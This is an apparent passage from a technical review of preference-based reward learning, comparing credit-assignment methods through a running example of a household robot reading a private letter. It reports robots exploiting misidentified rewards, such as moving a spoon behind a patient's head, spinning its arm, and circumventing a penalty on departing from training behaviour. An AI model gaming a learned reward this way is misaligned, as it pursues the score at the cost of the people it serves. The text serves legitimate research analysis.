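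More labels of the same kind would not change the table. Hindsight PRIOR adds the attention loss to every labelled pair and then averages over the pairs, so the attention loss keeps the same weight relative to the label loss however many labels there are. An ordinary Bayesian prior counts only once, so enough evidence outweighs it. To get that effect here, a designer would have to lower λ as labels accumulate. If λ started at 20 and fell in inverse proportion to the number of labels, it would reach 0.1 after a 200-fold increase, and the reward for reading the letter would settle at −1.50.

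Labels also correct the mistake only if they come from the right pairs. Suppose raters compare the letter clip with clips that share none of its steps. The rewards in the target column add up to 4, just as the true rewards do, so they predict those choices equally well while satisfying the attention loss perfectly. Training on these labels would therefore not push the reward for the letter below 0.08. Pairs of nearly identical clips would distinguish the target rewards from the true ones, but researchers may never request labels for them. Verma and Metcalf request labels for the most informative pairs, such as those where the predicted rewards are most uncertain. If the researchers measure uncertainty by how much several reward functions differ, and all of those functions were trained with the same attention loss, the functions may all rate reading the letter as harmless.

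Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward in principle, but their proof relies on very flexible comparisons, including one between a single step and an empty clip. That comparison would show whether the step is good or bad, and so fix the zero point that equal-length clips leave open. Skalse and colleagues leave for future work what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in practice.

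Their results also imply that occasional disagreement is useful. If 88 percent of choices favour the harmless clip, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 2. If every choice favours it, we learn that reading the letter is worse, but not by how much, and an importance guess could then strongly affect the size of the penalty. The guess also matters outside the training data. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learned reward moves to an environment with very different reachable states, it depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. The attention loss will have shaped those tendencies, so it can affect the reward if the household later gives the robot the key to a drawer full of old letters.

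### Rewards that fit the labels for the wrong reasons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a reward function on comparisons it has not seen can fail badly as a way to catch a bad one. *Causal confusion* means relying on something that merely accompanies what matters. They trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons for three simulated robot tasks, labeled by a program, and then trained policies on the learned rewards.

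| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost every training clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The reward function learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. These measures nearly match in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed happened to coincide with high reward in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards gave higher scores to these failures than to the behaviour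 of properly trained robots, so poor policy training did not cause them.

When Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the reward function, the feeding robot's success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy that also lacked the food's position still succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the drop came from hiding the position from the reward function. Noise in the labels also made behaviour worse, and high accuracy again did not rule this out. Some reward functions with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent.

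A wrong guess about the letter would be just as hard to spot. Suppose one comparison in 50 depends on a private letter, and the reward function does no better than chance on those. If the best possible accuracy on them is 88 percent, these errors lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A test set with many such pairs would expose the problem, but someone would first have to think of testing for private letters.

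Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for departing from the behaviour in the training clips. The policies learned to circumvent the penalty and performed even worse, though other versions of it might work.

Later work treats this as a general weakness of learned rewards. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* and compares it with what happens when agents learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Hwang and colleagues' red and blue boxes (2026) pose the same problem for preference labels. Assigning credit more accurately across steps would not solve it, because a method can identify the right moment in a clip and still reward the wrong feature of it.

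### Credit that can be negative

One way to remove the sign problem is to measure how much each part of an answer changes its score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

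Suppose a film review has two phrases. With only "disturbing to sit through" it scores −3, with only "deeply moving" it scores 8, and with both it scores 6. The first phrase changes the score by −3 if we add it first and by −2 if we add it second, so its credit is the average, −2.5. The second phrase changes the score by 8 or 9, so its credit is 8.5. The two credits add up to 6, the score of the whole review. In a similar review, SCAR gave negative credit to the words of "disturbing to sit through", while Attention Based Credit put much of its weight on the final full stop.

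The number of combinations doubles with every extra part, so Cao and colleagues divide longer answers into phrases or sentences and use an approximation that treats groups of neighbouring parts as blocks. On film reviews, the model trained with SCAR reached a mean reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 when the whole score came at the end and 7.73 when it was shared equally. A language model acting as judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from Attention Based Credit 60.3 percent of the time. On instruction-following tasks, a judge preferred SCAR's answers 54.9 percent of the time. For the same computing time on summaries, SCAR learned more slowly than Attention Based Credit when it worked token by token, but faster when it worked with phrases.

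SCAR's weak point is how it scores incomplete text. Cao and colleagues replace the missing parts with blank spaces and assume that the reward model can still judge what remains. In a later research proposal, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring partial texts unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Zhang, who also worked on SCAR, presents it as a solution, but an answer full of blanks seems open to the same objection. Li and colleagues' method has a related weakness, because it relies on the scores of unfinished answers. It scores the answer after each token and credits the token with the change, which can also be negative. The method needs far less computation and beat Attention Based Credit on question answering.

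Neither method would correct the robot's reward for reading the letter. Shapley values divide a score that a model has already learned to give. If that model just adds up the rewards for the steps, each step's Shapley value equals its existing reward, so a mistaken 0.08 stays 0.08. To get −2 instead, someone who knows that reading the letter is wrong would have to judge the clip with and without that step.

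### Changing one step at a time

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this with AI models in place of people. Its system compares robot clips using a language model and a model that reads images. When one clip is clearly better, the language model picks out the steps that seem to have caused the preference and makes one of them slightly worse, for instance by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. It then checks that the edited clip is worse. The original and edited clips form a near-identical pair of the kind that could correct the reward for the letter.

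The reward function trains on these pairs with an extra loss. With *s* for a state in the better clip and *s′* for its counterpart in the edited one, the loss is

$$\sum_{t\ \text{edited}} \ln\left(1+e^{\,r(s'_t)-r(s_t)}\right)+\sum_{t\ \text{unedited}} \left(r(s_t)-r(s'_t)\right)^2$$

The first part of the loss penalises the reward function unless the edited step gets a lower reward than the original. The second keeps the rewards for all other steps equal. If the harmless step's reward is 0, a reward of 0.08 for reading the letter gives a loss of 0.73 in the first part, while a reward of −2 gives 0.13. Unlike an attention target, this loss can give a single step a negative reward in a clip that is good overall.

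The evidence for better credit is fairly direct, because Wang and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones step by step. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a fit no better than a constant, and negative for anything worse. With the extra loss, R² rose from −1.31 to 0.78 on stacking cubes, from 0.01 to 0.84 on picking up an object, and from 0.68 to 0.87 on pressing a button. A real robot arm trained this way lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for an earlier method.

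The experiments used the tasks' own hand-coded rewards as the true rewards, so they tested whether a language model recognises progress at stacking cubes, not whether it recognises an intrusion. The same language model chooses the edit and checks the result. If the model fails to recognise that a letter might be private, it will not make the pair, and if it misjudges the pair, its check may repeat the mistake. The second part of the loss assumes that an edit doesn't change the value of anything else. That is reasonable for a short hesitation but less so for a letter, because handing over the post may be worth less once the robot has opened the letter.

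### Weights from an expert's demonstration

Gao and colleagues base importance on an expert demonstration. When their method compares clips, it calculates each clip's return as a sum of its rewards weighted by importance, as Preference Transformer does, rather than setting targets for the individual rewards.

They tested whether this placement matters by using the same expert-based weights in Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss instead. The table gives success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks.

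| Task | Extra loss, 100 labels | Extra loss, 200 labels | Weighted sum, 100 labels | Weighted sum, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 39.2% | 36.8% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| Pulling a handle | 31.2% | 32.8% | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| Turning a dial | 34.4% | 38.4% | 46.4% | 48.4% |

The weighted sum did better in every case, although results varied a lot between the five training runs. Gao and colleagues think the extra loss conflicts with the loss for mispredicting preferences. Doubling the labels hardly helped the method with the extra loss, as one would expect if more labels do not reduce that loss's influence on training. The weighted sum gained a lot on sweeping and less on the other tasks. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, it reached a success rate of 56.4 percent on closing a box, compared with 19.2 percent for Preference Transformer.

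A wrong weight still does damage in this design, but of a different kind. Suppose reading the letter has a weight of 0.02 in the comparison with the harmless clip. The labels then push its reward in the right direction, but only a tenth as strongly as with equal weights of 0.2. With few labels, the reward may stay close to where it started. With unlimited labels, it would overshoot, because it would have to reach −100 to produce a gap of 2 between the weighted returns.

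The demonstration is also likely to give the letter a low weight, because an expert who respects people's privacy never does anything like reading their letters. So the method gives the least weight to the robot's departures from good behaviour, including the harmful ones. This matters less when the robot is closing a box, because success depends on a few movements that the expert also makes. A rule that also gave large weights to striking departures might handle harms better, but it would give large weights to harmless differences in style too.

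### Marking which features matter

People can also say directly what is important. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which people add explanations to their judgements of whether an agent's behaviour was good or bad. It uses each explanation to make altered copies of the training data, so the agent learns more from each judgement. However, EXPAND's agent also receives a reward from its environment, so the explanations help it with a task that is already defined, whereas in preference-based learning they would have to help define the task.

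In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person demonstrates a task and gives an instruction, and a language model marks which parts of the state are relevant to the instruction. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes with any part marked irrelevant. This addresses the cause of reward confusion, because a reward function that ignores speed cannot learn to reward spinning. The language model can also use the demonstration to clarify a vague instruction.

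Tien and colleagues' experiments suggest the limits of such marking. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when they removed irrelevant features, and the more of them they left in, the worse it got. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant features did not help. The reward function had gone wrong over the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Any sensible person would mark that position as relevant, but the mark would not show how it matters. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant features all failed, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had successfully scratched the itch. The reward function's inputs already included all the measurements needed to work this out, but someone still had to name it as the thing people cared about.

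Wrongly marking a feature as irrelevant can do more harm than giving it a low weight. If the instruction is "bring me the post", a language model might well mark the name on each envelope as irrelevant, since the robot can carry the post without reading it. The masking loss would then push the reward function to give the same reward for a letter addressed to the person who gave the instruction and a letter addressed to someone else. Labels could still teach the reward function to distinguish the two letters if the penalty were weak, but with a strong penalty it would ignore the name.
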